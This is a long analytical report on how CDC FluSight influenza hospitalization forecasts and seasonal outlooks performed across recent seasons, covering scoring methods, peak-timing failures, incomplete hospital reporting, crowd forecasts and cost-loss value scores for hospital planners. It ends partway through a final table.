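The CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* calculated the WIS from the natural logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes, so the score depends on the ratio of forecast to outcome rather than the difference between them.

| Forecast | Outcome | Error in admissions | Error on the log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.69 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 0.69 |
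| 150 | 100 | 50 | 0.41 |

(Analysts often add one to every count first, since zero has no logarithm, and this slightly changes the results for small numbers.)

The CDC used the logarithm because a handful of populous states would otherwise largely decide the ranking. That is sensible for comparing modeling teams, but it means the errors in the first two rows count as equally bad, though one involves ten patients and the other a thousand. Similarly, within a state, forecasting twice the true figure in a quiet week in April counts as much as doing so at the peak, when the hospitals are full.

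The last two rows also show that a low forecast gets a larger penalty than a high one that misses by the same 50 admissions. A high forecast would have to reach 200 to score as badly. This might suit hospitals that worry more about shortages than about idle beds, but the imbalance comes from taking logarithms and wasn't derived from the cost of a bed. It also doesn't encourage teams to forecast high. Taking logarithms doesn't change which outcome a team thinks has a 90% chance of not being exceeded, so honest quantiles are still the best ones to submit.

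Whether a model beats the baseline can depend on the scale used for scoring. Mathis and colleagues scored the 2022–23 forecasts on both ordinary counts and a log scale. A Johns Hopkins model had a relative WIS of 1.88 on counts, far worse than the baseline, but 0.82 on the log scale, clearly better than the baseline. Another model went from 0.84 on counts to 1.07 on the log scale. The top five models were the same on both scales, so the choice of scale matters less to a planner who uses only the leading models.

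In 2023–24 the CDC also combined scores with a geometric mean, which lets it compare teams that submitted for different states. A geometric mean of errors gives the weeks with the largest errors, which are likely to matter most to a hospital, less influence on the ranking than an ordinary average would. For example, errors of 10 and 1,000 have an ordinary average of 505 but a geometric mean of 100. The geometric mean had the opposite effect on scores for the ILI forecasts, where it was applied to probabilities and made rare, very bad forecasts count heavily.

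### Five seasons of results

| Season | Models ranked | CDC ensemble's place | Ensemble's intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 23 | 2nd | 95% intervals held 86% of the time |
| 2022–23 | 18 | 5th | 95% intervals held 81% of the time |
| 2023–24 | 28 | Beat 27 of the 28 | 95% intervals held over 90% of the time |
| 2024–25 | 43 | 20th | 90% intervals held 76% of the time |
| 2025–26 | 39 | 7th | National 95% intervals missed the late-December rise and the January fall |

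In 2021–22, five of the 21 outside models beat the baseline, which carries last week's number forward. The CDC's own ensemble also beat it. In 2022–23, 11 of the 16 outside models and the ensemble beat the baseline. In 2023–24, the baseline beat nine of the teams' models, and only one model, flusion, from the University of Massachusetts, beat the ensemble.

The table's 2024–25 row comes from Lemaitre and Lessler, who added up each model's WIS on ordinary counts. Their method also ranked the ensemble lower in 2023–24, at 8th of 33, so part of the apparent drop from 2nd to 20th is due to the scoring, but the rest looks real. Delphi describes the 2024–25 season as higher and longer than those before it, and found that most teams' 95% intervals were too narrow. Delphi reports an average WIS of 128.6 for the best model and 140.8 for the ensemble.

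The review *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* ranked the ensemble consistently high, using log-scale relative WIS for the admissions seasons through 2024–25. Hines and colleagues also found that statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning models in the ILI years, but this advantage disappeared with the move to admissions. Teams that had taken part for more years tended to be more accurate, and the link was statistically significant in four seasons. This may be because experience improves a team's models or because weak teams drop out.

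For 2025–26, the CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) covers 39 of the 53 models that 34 teams submitted. The ensemble ranked seventh and was one of 12 models that beat the baseline in every jurisdiction. This consistency is a better reason to use it than its rank. In 2022–23, the ensemble's relative WIS ranged from 0.63 in its best state to 1.00 in its worst. Across all the models, the range was 0.32 to 12.35, so at least one model had more than 12 times the baseline's error in some state. A health department that picked a model because of its national rank could have received poor forecasts for its own state. In 2023–24, forecasts generally had the largest advantage over the baseline in populous places such as Texas and California, and the smallest in places such as Alaska and Puerto Rico.

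The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control runs a similar project, RespiCast. It collects forecasts of influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infections, so it resembles the old FluSight more than the current one. A German project comes closer to hospital planning. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) evaluated forecasts of doctors' consultations and of hospital admissions for severe respiratory infections, which include illnesses other than flu. Most models beat simple benchmarks, and their intervals were well calibrated overall. But many predicted curves that were too flat and turned down too early. For hospital admissions, the predicted downturn came in late January, but the actual peak was in mid-February.

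### Failures at the start and the peak

Delphi found that its own models and the best ones from other teams made the same mistake in the United States that winter, predicting the downturn too soon. It also found that errors were about twice as large around the peak as before or after it, and that almost no model was close to right there. Higher admissions explain at least part of the doubling. Delphi defined the peak period as the weeks when admissions were at least half of a state's maximum, and when admissions double, the same percentage error is twice as large when counted in admissions.

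Coverage doesn't have this problem, because an outcome is either inside the interval or outside it, and it shows the same pattern. Averaged over the 2022–23 season, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome 86% of the time one week ahead and 78% of the time four weeks ahead. In the worst week for the one-week forecasts, in late November 2022, when admissions were climbing steeply, the intervals contained the outcome in only 29% of places. In the worst week for the four-week forecasts, coverage was 15%.

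This pattern is worse for planners than the averages imply, because the forecasts failed in many places at once. In that November week, the outcome fell outside the 95% interval in about seven places in ten. If the intervals failed at random, a state would have a miss about one week in 20, and its neighbors would usually be able to lend staff or take patients.

Later seasons had the same weak points. In 2023–24, the ensemble's national 50% interval missed the rise in November and the decline in January, and coverage was lowest on December 30, at the peak. A 50% interval should miss half the time, but in 2025–26 the 95% intervals missed too. The CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) put likely national admissions for the week ending December 27 between 5,400 and 26,800. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *When flu season may peak*, the first count for that week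 was 33,301, up from 19,000 the week before. The CDC's evaluation later put the season's peak in that week, at more than 40,000 admissions, about 50% above the top of the forecast range.

Hospitals also had little time to use the forecast. Admissions started to rise in mid-November, but the CDC did not begin publishing that season's forecasts on its website until December 12, nine days before the peak week began. The evaluation covers forecasts up to May 20, so about three-quarters of the weekly rounds came after the peak.

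The forecasts then lagged as admissions fell. With nearly 40,000 admissions reported for the latest week, the CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 7, 2026* (2026) gave a likely range of 18,100 to 64,300 for the week ending January 24. Becker's Hospital Review's *Flu admissions dip* reports that the next count was 27,428. The CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 14, 2026* (2026) then gave a range of 7,800 to 43,400 for the week ending January 31, lowering the bottom of the range by more than half. For a manager deciding whether to keep a surge ward open, the forecast followed the latest count more than it anticipated the next one.

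In December, the CDC's forecast page carried only the standing caution that ensembles may miss rapid changes. By January 7, the CDC had added that performance had declined in recent weeks and that readers should treat the forecasts "with greater caution". *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 11, 2026* (CDC, 2026) still included a milder version of this warning. The January warning was useful to anyone planning for the rest of the winter, but it came 11 days after the peak week ended.

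Forecasters may not be able to do much about this. At the start of a surge, the latest counts are a week old and look much like an ordinary fluctuation. Near the peak, a model that assumes the decline will begin at the usual time will predict it too early in a long season like 2024–25, while one that extends the recent trend will overshoot when flu falls as abruptly as it did in January 2026. An ensemble's forecast falls between those of such models, which protects it from the worst errors but also makes it slow to signal a turn.

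### An interval that holds but doesn't help

In calmer weeks the prediction intervals usually contain the actual number of admissions, but they may still be too wide for planning. The CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) gave a likely range of 4,100 to 24,000 admissions for the week ending February 28, with the upper end nearly six times the lower.

The outcome almost certainly fell inside the February forecast's interval, so the forecast would count as a success in a coverage calculation. The CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) recorded 9,130 admissions for the following week, which ended on March 7, and the size of the drop implies at least about 9,800 the week before. For the outcome to have been above 24,000, admissions would have had to fall by more than 60% in a single week, when flu's share of emergency department visits fell only slightly.

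For a hospital system that admits 1% of the country's flu patients and keeps each for five days, the range would mean 41 to 240 new patients in the week and about 29 to 171 occupied beds. No manager could sensibly staff for both ends. The middle quantiles would be more useful, as would the forecast of a likely decrease, which turned out to be right. The February intervals were too wide to plan on, but the forecasters could not simply have narrowed them, because intervals of similar width in December had missed the peak.

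National figures also hide differences between regions. In the peak week of the 2025–26 season, the CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* shows 15.0 admissions per 100,000 people in the region that includes New York, compared with 3.4 in the region that includes California. A hospital would do better to start from its state's forecast and its own admissions.

### Incomplete reports from hospitals

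The admission counts are uncertain when forecasters need them. On December 10, 2025, fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported complete data for the latest week, both nationally and in 29 individual states. California and Texas were among those states, and both were still below 80% in March.

Late reports can obscure the peak in admissions. Initial figures showed admissions rising from 33,301 in the week ending December 27 to nearly 40,000 the following week, and a specialist quoted by Becker's Hospital Review said on December 30 that the curve was nowhere near leveling off. In the final data, admissions peaked in the week ending December 27. No forecasting model could have identified this peak from the counts available at the time.

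Such large revisions may be a newer problem. Mathis and colleagues report that 94% of updates to state counts in 2021–22, and 83% in 2022–23, changed the count by fewer than ten admissions. Mandatory reporting later lapsed from May through October 2024. Delphi tested how much incomplete data affected accuracy by giving one of its 2024–25 models the final figures instead of those available at the time. The model's error fell by about 20%, with most of the improvement before and during the peak. More complete reporting by hospitals could therefore improve forecasts as much as a better model would.

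Missing reports also make an accurate forecast less useful to planners. FluSight's target is the number of admissions that hospitals report. If a fifth of a state's hospitals never submit a complete count, a forecast can match the official total and still underestimate the number of patients who need beds.

### Forecasting the direction

FluSight teams may submit probabilities for five trends, from a sharp fall to a sharp rise, which are closer to the way many planners think. Someone deciding whether to cancel leave or close a surge ward may need only the direction of change, and a forecast can be right about the direction but wrong about the size. On December 10, 2025, the CDC said in its public summary that national admissions would likely increase. They did, but the forecast range was far too low.

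The one-line summaries on January 7 and January 14 both forecast that admissions would "remain stable or have an uncertain trend". A hospital can keep its current rosters if admissions are going to stay level, but it should keep staff on call if the trend is uncertain. The summaries don't distinguish these two cases, but the probabilities for the five trends can. An 80% chance of little change means stability, while a 20% chance of each trend means that the forecaster has no idea where admissions are heading.

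A team's ranking does not show how well it forecasts trends, because the CDC's 2023–24 evaluation scored only the quantile forecasts of admissions, using WIS and coverage. A model could do well on both measures and still be poor at estimating the chance of a sharp rise, because sharp rises happen in only a few weeks of the year.

### Models written by AI

Influpaint uses the same kind of AI as image generators, but people designed it. In a newer approach, a language model writes a forecasting program, a computer scores the program on past data, and the language model then writes variations on the most promising versions. Google researchers have built a system of this kind, and in tests on past data its programs beat the CDC's ensemble at forecasting hospital admissions for COVID-19, though not for flu.

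*Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (Shamsi, 2026) reports that FluEns, a model from Google's Science AI team, came first in the CDC's evaluation of the 2025–26 FluSight season. The name "science AI" doesn't make clear how much of the program a language model wrote, but the result is strong evidence of accuracy either way. Teams submit their forecasts before the outcomes exist, so nobody could have tuned the model to that winter's data, and FluEns finished ahead of an ensemble of dozens of rival models.

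First place doesn't show that FluEns was better at turning points, because the ranking averages over a whole season, most of which came after the peak. A model could rank first by being slightly more accurate in all the ordinary weeks. Lemaitre and Lessler say that Influpaint often anticipated turning points when they ran it on past seasons, but those runs used revised counts that no forecaster had at the time. Comparing FluEns's forecasts from early December and early January with the ensemble's would be a better test. The CDC keeps every submission in a public repository, so a health department with an available analyst could make this comparison for its own state before relying on the model.

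The current season is already a hard test for forecasters. In October, ABC News' *Flu hospitalization rate at highest level for this time of year* (2026) reported that the rate was the highest for that point in the year since 2010, although still low. Endemicity's *Influenza* (2026), a website that tracks CDC data, put admissions at 17,955 for the week ending November 28, up 75% in three weeks. Another 75% rise over the next three weeks would bring admissions to about 31,400 for the week ending December 19. The CDC forecast of December 2 ranges from 14,200, which would be a decline, to 53,300, well above last winter's peak of about 40,000.

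## The CDC's seasonal outlook: judging a forecast made before the season

The CDC also publishes an outlook for the whole fall and winter. The first came out in September 2023, and the next two in August. The outlook covers flu, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of severe chest infections in infants and older adults, because all three fill hospital beds in the same months. It focuses on the combined peak, the highest weekly rate of hospital admissions for the three viruses together. The CDC measures this rate with RESP-NET, a surveillance network covering roughly 8–10% of the US population, so the figures differ somewhat from the admission counts that FluSight teams forecast.

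### How the CDC makes the outlook

The CDC's *Evaluating the 2023-2024 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook* describes two scenarios that the agency built from parts of past winters for its first outlook. Both used the same moderate COVID-19 wave. Scenario A added the moderate flu of 2019–20, with the two peaks three weeks apart. Scenario B added the severe flu of 2017–18, with both peaks in the same week. The combined peak was about 20% lower than the previous winter's in Scenario A and about the same in Scenario B.

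In 2024 the CDC added a formal survey of experts. According to the CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook*, 19 specialists answered a questionnaire that the agency designed with Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. The specialists then discussed their disagreements at a workshop and could revise their answers. The CDC used the results in the outlook and as inputs to its scenario models. In 2025, for example, it modeled COVID-19 with and without a new variant that could partly escape immunity.

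The CDC called the 2024 outlook "not a precise forecast" and later wrote that it had not meant it as a forecast at all. This is fair for the scenarios, since a model that assumed a new variant should not be faulted if none appears. The Flu Scenario Modeling Hub, whose projections the CDC has also used, similarly aims to compare possible epidemics rather than estimate what will happen. But the outlook's main prediction is unconditional. In 2025 the CDC expected that the combined peak would likely be within 20% of the previous season's. That is a forecast in the ordinary sense, and the CDC itself checks it against the outcome.

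### What a planner can still change in August

By August, clinics have already ordered their vaccine, but a hospital can still hire seasonal nurses, negotiate with staffing agencies, limit holiday leave and decide how many planned operations to book for January. A health department can still add vaccination clinics or hold them earlier. FluSight's weekly forecasts come too late for most of these decisions, so the outlook fills a gap. It also reaches hospitals quickly. The American Hospital Association's *CDC releases 2025-26 respiratory disease season outlook* (2025) reported the outlook nine days after its release on August 25.

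Most hospitals presumably start from last winter's plan, and a forecast of a similar peak gives them no reason to change it. The outlook would help mainly in a year when the CDC correctly expected something different.

### The 2025–26 outlook and the outcome

The combined peak in 2024–25 was 19.5 admissions per 100,000 people, so "within 20%" meant anything from 15.6 to 23.4. According to the CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, the next season peaked at 16.6 in the week ending January 3, 2026. That was about 15% lower than the year before and inside the range.

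The table converts these rates into beds for an area with a million people. It assumes that each patient stays five days and that admissions are steady, so the number of occupied beds is weekly admissions times 5/7.

| | Peak rate per 100,000 | Weekly admissions | Occupied beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the expected range | 15.6 | 156 | 111 |
| 2025–26 outcome | 16.6 | 166 | 119 |
| Previous winter | 19.5 | 195 | 139 |
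| Top of the expected range | 23.4 | 234 | 167 |

Hospitals that prepared for the top of the range would have had 48 beds to spare, and those that prepared for the bottom would have been eight short. Repeating the previous winter's plan would have left 20 spare. But these are national averages, and regions differ by much more than 20%. That winter, peak-week flu admissions differed more than fourfold between the New York and California regions.

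The forecast for the total was right, but the forecasts for the individual viruses were much less accurate. COVID-19 peaked at 2.0 weekly admissions per 100,000 people, less than half of the previous winter's 4.2. For a million people, that difference is 22 admissions a week. In August the CDC had expected a peak similar to or higher than the previous winter's, and in December it still expected a similar one. The CDC suggests several possible reasons for the lower peak, including immunity left over from a large summer wave, milder variants and less testing. Its scenario models also overestimated the COVID-19 peak but got its timing about right.

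RSV peaked at 3.0, compared with 3.9 the year before. The CDC calls this "approximately 20% lower" and consistent with its expectation of a peak within 20%. But the fall from 3.9 to 3.0 is 23%, and even the most favorable rounding of the two figures leaves it just over 20%. The CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook* (2026), published in March, gave an estimate of 3.2 for the same week, so the later revision to 3.0 moved the peak from just inside the expected range to just outside it.

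The CDC forecast that the flu season would fall in the "moderate" severity category, and its later assessment classed the season as moderate. Slides from December 19, 2025, included in the Center for Outbreak Response Innovation's *CORI Community of Practice November Special Session* (2025), give the CDC's reasons for the forecast. The previous season had been severe, severe seasons are less common than moderate ones, and no two consecutive seasons in recent years had been severe. By the date of the slides, the CDC had lowered its confidence to "low" because a new branch of the H3N2 flu virus, subclade K, was dominant. Flu peaked in the week that ended eight days later.

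Flu admissions in the "moderate" season peaked at 13.3 per 100,000, nearly as high as in the high-severity season before, when the peak was 13.6 according to Metaculus' *What will be the maximum weekly rate of new hospital admissions*. Both peaks are well above the 10.2 that the CDC used in 2023 to represent severe flu. The "moderate" label may still be correct, because the CDC's severity classes also include outpatient visits and deaths, but it is a poor guide to how many beds hospitals will need.

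### Earlier outlooks had the same weakness

In August 2024, the CDC expected a combined peak similar to or lower than the previous winter's 21 per 100,000. The CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports a combined peak of 19.3, again within the expected range. The agency later revised that figure to 19.5. The CDC had also expected a flu peak similar to or lower than 8.9, but flu reached 13.6, about 50% higher, in the first high-severity season since 2017–18.

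This miss did not show in the total because a fall in COVID-19 from 7.8 to 4.2 offset most of the rise in flu. The total was also lower because COVID-19 and RSV peaked at the start of January and flu a month later. If all three had peaked in the same week, the combined rate would have been about 21.7.

Errors also offset each other in the first outlook. The combined peak in 2023–24 fell between scenarios A and B, even though COVID-19 contributed less than either scenario assumed and RSV contributed more. The CDC concluded that the scenarios had given planners "useful ranges".

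Errors for individual viruses matter less to someone counting general beds if the total is right, since a bed can take a patient with any of the three viruses. But an infant with RSV needs a children's bed, flu and COVID-19 need different antivirals, and a campaign for one vaccine does nothing for the other diseases. The errors also may not offset each other in future seasons. A bad flu season together with a COVID-19 wave like that of 2023–24 would have pushed the total well above what hospitals had seen in either year.

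The combined forecast also looks less impressive next to a baseline of "the same as last year". The 2025 outlook was last year's figure plus or minus 20%, so it couldn't do much better or worse than that baseline. A forecast of "within 20% of last year" could also be correct every year while the peak fell by 15% annually, which would leave it only about half as high after four years.

### What "likely" leaves out

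The 2024 outlook gave the experts' probabilities, so it is possible to score it.

| Combined peak compared with 2023–24 | Probability | Log score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20% | 54% | −0.62 |
| At least 20% lower | 28% | −1.27 |
| At least 20% higher | 18% | −1.71 |

The peak was within 20%, so the experts scored −0.62. Someone who knew nothing and gave each of the three outcomes an equal chance would have scored −1.10.

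For 2025–26, the CDC wrote in its summaries and evaluation only that the peak would "likely" be within 20% of last year's. Some readers will take "likely" to mean 55% and others 90%. The forecast's log score was −0.60 if it meant 55%, about the same as the year before, and −0.11 if it meant 90%, a much better score. Had the peak fallen outside the range, the scores would have been −0.80 and −2.30, respectively. Without a number, the CDC risks no more by sounding sure than by sounding doubtful, and nobody can judge the forecast beyond noting that the outcome fell in the range.

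Calibration has the same problem. Suppose the CDC says "likely" in ten successive outlooks and is right in six. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated if "likely" means 60%, but badly overconfident if it means 90%, so the record alone can't show whether they are well calibrated.

The CDC attaches confidence levels to its statements, but these aren't probabilities. They seem to describe how good the evidence is. In 2024, for example, the agency gave a roughly 80% chance of a similar or lower combined peak "with low confidence". The levels weren't much help that year, because the combined forecast turned out to be right, while the flu forecast, in which the agency had moderate confidence, was wrong.

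Even if the outlook gave percentages, it would be hard to check, because the CDC issues only one outlook a year and has evaluated three. Separate probabilities for each virus and region would give evaluators more forecasts to check, though regions tend to have bad winters together. Planners could also use the probabilities immediately, because a hospital can weigh an 18% chance of a much higher peak against the cost of preparing for it.

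### What the crowd expected

Metaculus asks its users to forecast the same peaks and publishes ranges with probabilities. The table shows the weighted interval score (WIS), where lower is better, for the forecasts of October 24, 2025 in Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26 Monthly Update* (2025), calculated from the median and the one published interval. The last column gives the score for a single-number forecast that repeats the previous winter's peak.

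| Peak admissions per 100,000 | Crowd's median (50% interval) | Outcome | Crowd's WIS | Last winter's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 17.4 (14.7–20.9) | 16.6 | 1.30 | 2.9 |
| Flu | 9.8 (8.4–11.2) | 13.3 | 3.03 | 0.3 |
| COVID-19 | 4.1 (2.8–5.9) | 2.0 | 1.75 | 2.2 |
| RSV | 3.5 (2.9–4.0) | 3.0 | 0.35 | 0.9 |

The crowd's forecasts were closer than last winter's values for three of the four peaks but much further off for flu. Its combined forecast was only 0.8 too high, again partly by luck, because its flu forecast was 3.5 too low and its COVID-19 forecast 2.1 too high, and these errors offset each other. The comparison with the CDC isn't quite fair either, since the crowd had two more months of information.

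Two of the four 50% intervals contained the outcome, which is what good calibration would produce, but four related outcomes from one winter are weak evidence. The previous season's flu result is more worrying. Metaculus users gave at most about a 25% chance that flu would peak above 10.7 in 2024–25, and it peaked at 13.6. Peaks above the 50% interval two years in a row could still be chance, since they would occur about one time in 16 if the forecasts were well calibrated and the years independent.

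Even so, a planner can do more with these numerical forecasts than with the word "likely". The combined interval implied a one in four chance of more than 209 weekly admissions per million people, or about 149 beds, and a hospital system could decide whether that risk justified hiring more nurses. If it had prepared for the upper end of the flu interval, it would have been about 15 beds short for flu patients. It could then have used that shortfall to judge how much to trust the next forecast.

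Public health officials can also make such forecasts themselves. For *Beyond Traditional Surveillance*, Hoyt, Bergren and colleagues (2025) collected 103 forecasts of Pennsylvania's peak hospitalizations in 2024–25 from officials at a workshop and compared them with computational models. Betting markets have done poorly so far. For *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) studied 16 markets on the season's running total of flu hospitalizations on Polymarket, a betting site. The markets scored worse than more than three-quarters of FluSight entries, and adding their odds to the CDC's ensemble brought no improvement on two of three measures. In one early market, bettors put the chance of the running total falling at nearly 8%, though a running total can't fall. Bettors traded only about $15,000 to $25,000 in an average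 week, so there was little reward for correcting such mistakes. The study didn't test bets on the height of the peak, and bigger markets might do better.

### When the peak will come

A hospital that hires nurses for ten weeks needs to know which ten weeks to cover. In October 2025, Metaculus users centered their forecast of the flu peak on January 10, with a 50% interval from December 27 to February 8. Flu peaked in the week ending December 27, but they didn't recognize the peak when it came. On January 8, according to Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26 Monthly Update* (2026), they still expected a flu peak of 10.7 and had moved their timing forecasts to a few days later. They had also expected RSV to peak around January 5, but it peaked in late February.

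The CDC lists an outlook for 2026–27 on its website, but nobody can evaluate a forecast of the peak until the winter is over. Goodman (2026), in *The CDC stays quiet on flu as an early season catches many*, reported on November 24 that flu had arrived weeks earlier than expected, before many people had been vaccinated. A week later, Twenter (2026), in *Hospitalizations rising for flu, COVID and RSV*, described rates climbing earlier than usual and straining hospitals. A hospital whose seasonal nurses start in January could be short of staff in December, even if the peak is no higher than last winter's.

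## Whether to prepare for a severe season: forecasts scored by cost and loss

In August 2024, the CDC's experts gave an 18% chance of a much higher peak. A hospital needed a rule for deciding whether that chance justified hiring extra nurses. Weather forecasters worked out such a rule about a century ago, and in January 2026 researchers in Sweden used it to score flu forecasts.

### When it pays to prepare

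Suppose that preparing costs C and that an unprepared hospital suffers a loss of L in a severe season. A planner who prepares pays C whatever happens. One who doesn't prepare pays nothing in a mild season and loses L in a severe one, so if the probability of a severe season is p, the expected loss is p × L. Preparing is cheaper on average when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L

C/L is the planner's cost-loss ratio. If the nurses cost $2 million and a severe winter without them would cost $10 million, the ratio is 0.2, and the hospital should hire them whenever the chance of a severe winter is above 20%. If the forecast chance is 18%, this hospital should not hire them, but a second hospital that stands to lose $20 million has a ratio of 0.1 and should.

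In *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), Richardson traces this model to a 1922 paper by the Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström. The simple version assumes that preparing prevents the whole loss, but extra nurses would prevent only part of it. Richardson shows that the same rule works for partial protection if the planner divides the cost by the loss that preparing would prevent. If the $2 million of nursing prevents only $4 million of the $10 million loss, the ratio is 0.5, and the hospital should wait until the forecast probability of a severe season is much higher.

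Many of the losses in a severe flu season have no obvious price. Hughes, Doyle and colleagues (2019), in *Notes from the Field*, mention strained hospitals and emergency departments and spot shortages of antivirals in 2017–18. According to Richardson, planners don't need prices if they can say which risks they would accept. The cost-loss ratio is the probability of a severe season at which a planner would be equally willing to pay for preparation or take the chance. A health department could therefore estimate its own ratio by asking its managers how likely a severe season would have to be for them to start preparing. Managers who particularly fear a disaster will name a lower figure than the financial costs imply.

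The rule also assumes that the forecast probabilities are reliable. If a model gives a 30% chance of a severe season but severe seasons follow only 10% of the time, a planner with a cost-loss ratio of 0.2 will keep paying for preparations that aren't worth their cost. Weather forecasters can correct such a model by adjusting its probabilities to match its record, but this is harder for flu because forecasters see only one season a year instead of a new outcome every day.

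### The value score

To find out what a forecast is worth, an evaluator can go back over past seasons and add up what a planner would have spent by following it. The value score compares this expense with two others:

value score = (baseline expense − forecast expense) / (baseline expense − perfect expense)

The baseline expense is what a planner would incur knowing only how often severe seasons have occurred. The perfect expense is what a planner would incur by always knowing what is coming and preparing only in severe seasons. A forecast scores 1 if it saved as much as perfect knowledge would have, and 0 if it saved nothing over the baseline. A negative score, which has no lower limit, means that the planner would have done better to ignore the forecast.

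In *A skill score based on economic value for probability forecasts*, Wilks (2001) proposed calculating this score for every possible cost-loss ratio and plotting the results as a curve, because a forecast can be valuable to one planner and harmful to another. The potential benefit is greatest when the ratio is close to the historical frequency of the event. A planner with a ratio of 0.01 should prepare nearly every year and one with a ratio of 0.9 hardly ever, so few forecasts would change either decision. But if severe seasons come one year in seven and the ratio is also one in seven, always preparing and never preparing cost the same in the long run, so the historical frequency alone gives the planner no reason to choose one over the other.

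### Seven winters of flu forecasts

Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation*, applied the value score to FluSight forecasts of peak influenza-like illness (ILI) in eight seasons, from 2010–11 to 2017–18. They defined a severe season as one in which ILI peaked above 6.6% of outpatient visits. In their analysis, a planner reads each model's forecast when ILI first crosses the CDC's threshold for the start of the season, and prepares if the probability of a severe peak exceeds the cost-loss ratio. ILI never crossed the CDC threshold in 2011–12, and of the remaining seven seasons, only 2017–18 was severe.

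A forecast at the start of the season arrives later than the CDC's August outlook but usually well before the peak. Planners often still have time to hire agency nurses or postpone operations, so a flu forecast could plausibly improve the decision about whether to prepare for a severe season.

The ranking by value was very different from the ranking by accuracy. CU-BMA, a Columbia University model that combines several others, had the highest average value, 0.47, despite having the second-worst log score of these models. ReichLab-KDE, which FluSight used as its historical baseline, had the second-highest value and the worst log score. All the other models averaged below zero, including the ensemble and the models from Carnegie Mellon's Delphi group that had led the accuracy ranking.

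The table shows where CU-BMA's value came from at two cost-loss ratios, assuming an unprepared hospital loses $10 million in a severe season. Gerlee and colleagues' baseline planner believes that 32% of seasons are severe, so the planner prepares every year if the ratio is below 0.32 and never if it is above.

| Over seven seasons | Ratio 0.2 (preparing costs $2 million) | Ratio 0.5 (preparing costs $5 million) |
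|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Prepares 7 times: $14 million | Never prepares, is caught once: $10 million |
| CU-BMA | Prepares for 2017–18 and one mild season: $4 million | Prepares for 2017–18 only: $5 million |
| Perfect knowledge | Prepares for 2017–18 only: $2 million | Prepares for 2017–18 only: $5 million |
| CU-BMA's value score | (14 − 4) / (14 − 2) = 0.83 | (10 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 1 |

CU-BMA gave the 2017–18 season a better than even chance of being severe, and it gave only one of the other six seasons more than a 20% chance. This record is impressive but covers only seven seasons.

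The negative averages came from planners with low ratios, for whom a severe season is many times more expensive than preparing. Under the baseline, these planners prepare every year. Because that already includes every possible false alarm, a forecast can cost them more than the baseline only by missing a severe season, and the seven years included only one. At a ratio of 0.05, preparing costs $0.5 million a year, so over seven years the baseline costs $3.5 million and perfect knowledge costs $0.5 million. Following a model that never recommends preparing costs $10 million, for a value score of (3.5 − 10) / (3.5 − 0.5) = −2.17. The models that averaged below zero did so largely because they had given too little probability to a severe peak in 2017–18.

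The comparison with accuracy is also inexact, because Gerlee and colleagues took the log-score ranking from the original FluSight evaluation, which covered all the seasonal targets. A model could have ranked poorly there because it was bad at forecasting when the season would start or peak, which has no effect on the value score. Some of the disagreement between the two rankings may therefore arise because they cover different targets.

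The timing of the forecast mattered for some models. The value of CU-EAKFC-SIRS, another Columbia model, improved as the season went on, as did its log score. The Los Alamos model's log score also improved toward the peak, but the model's value didn't. This can happen because value changes only when a probability crosses the planner's ratio. If the chance of a severe peak rises from 25% to 45% in a season that turns out to be severe, the forecast is much more accurate, but a planner with a ratio of 0.5 still won't prepare.

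### The baseline and the one severe season

The baseline's figure of 0.32 is hard to explain. Gerlee and colleagues describe it as the fraction of seasons that were severe, but they don't list the seasons. One severe season in seven is 0.14. Biggerstaff, Kniss and colleagues (2017), who calculated the 6.6% threshold for the CDC, found in *Systematic Assessment of Multiple Routine and Near Real-Time Indicators* that ILI exceeded it in two of the 13 seasons from 2003–04 to 2015–16, or 0.15. The CDC intended each season to have about a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold. Counting every season that the CDC classed as high severity also gives a lower figure than 0.32. According to its *Past Flu Season Severity Assessments*, these were four of the 21 seasons it had assessed by 2024–25, or 0.19.

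A baseline that expects too many severe seasons is easy to beat. At a ratio of 0.3, a planner who follows it prepares every year and spends $21 million over the seven seasons. A planner who never prepared would have lost $10 million once, and one with perfect knowledge would have spent $3 million. Never preparing therefore scores (21 − 10) / (21 − 3) = 0.61, though it uses no information. The same problem occurs at any ratio between 0.14 and 0.32, where following the baseline means preparing every year even though never preparing would have cost less. A value of 0.6 in this range may show only that a model seldom predicted severe seasons.

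Richardson avoids this by setting the baseline expense to that of always preparing or never preparing, whichever was cheaper over the period, so neither policy can score above zero. This gives the baseline an advantage, because it uses the frequency of severe seasons over the whole period, which nobody could have known at the start. Gerlee and colleagues also plotted scores against a baseline that uses only data from earlier seasons, which is closer to what a real planner would have had.

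CU-BMA's score holds up well under the change of baseline, but it is much more sensitive to which seasons count as severe. Biggerstaff and colleagues classed 2014–15 as high-severity, but Gerlee and colleagues count it as normal because its ILI peak stayed below 6.6%. The CDC classes a season by outpatient visits, hospital admissions and deaths, and generally requires two of the three to be high before it calls the season "high". A hospital would probably want a warning of a winter like 2014–15 even if outpatient clinics were not exceptionally busy, but CU-BMA would not have given one at either ratio.

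| | Value at ratio 0.2 | Value at ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CU-BMA, as in the study | 0.83 | 1 |
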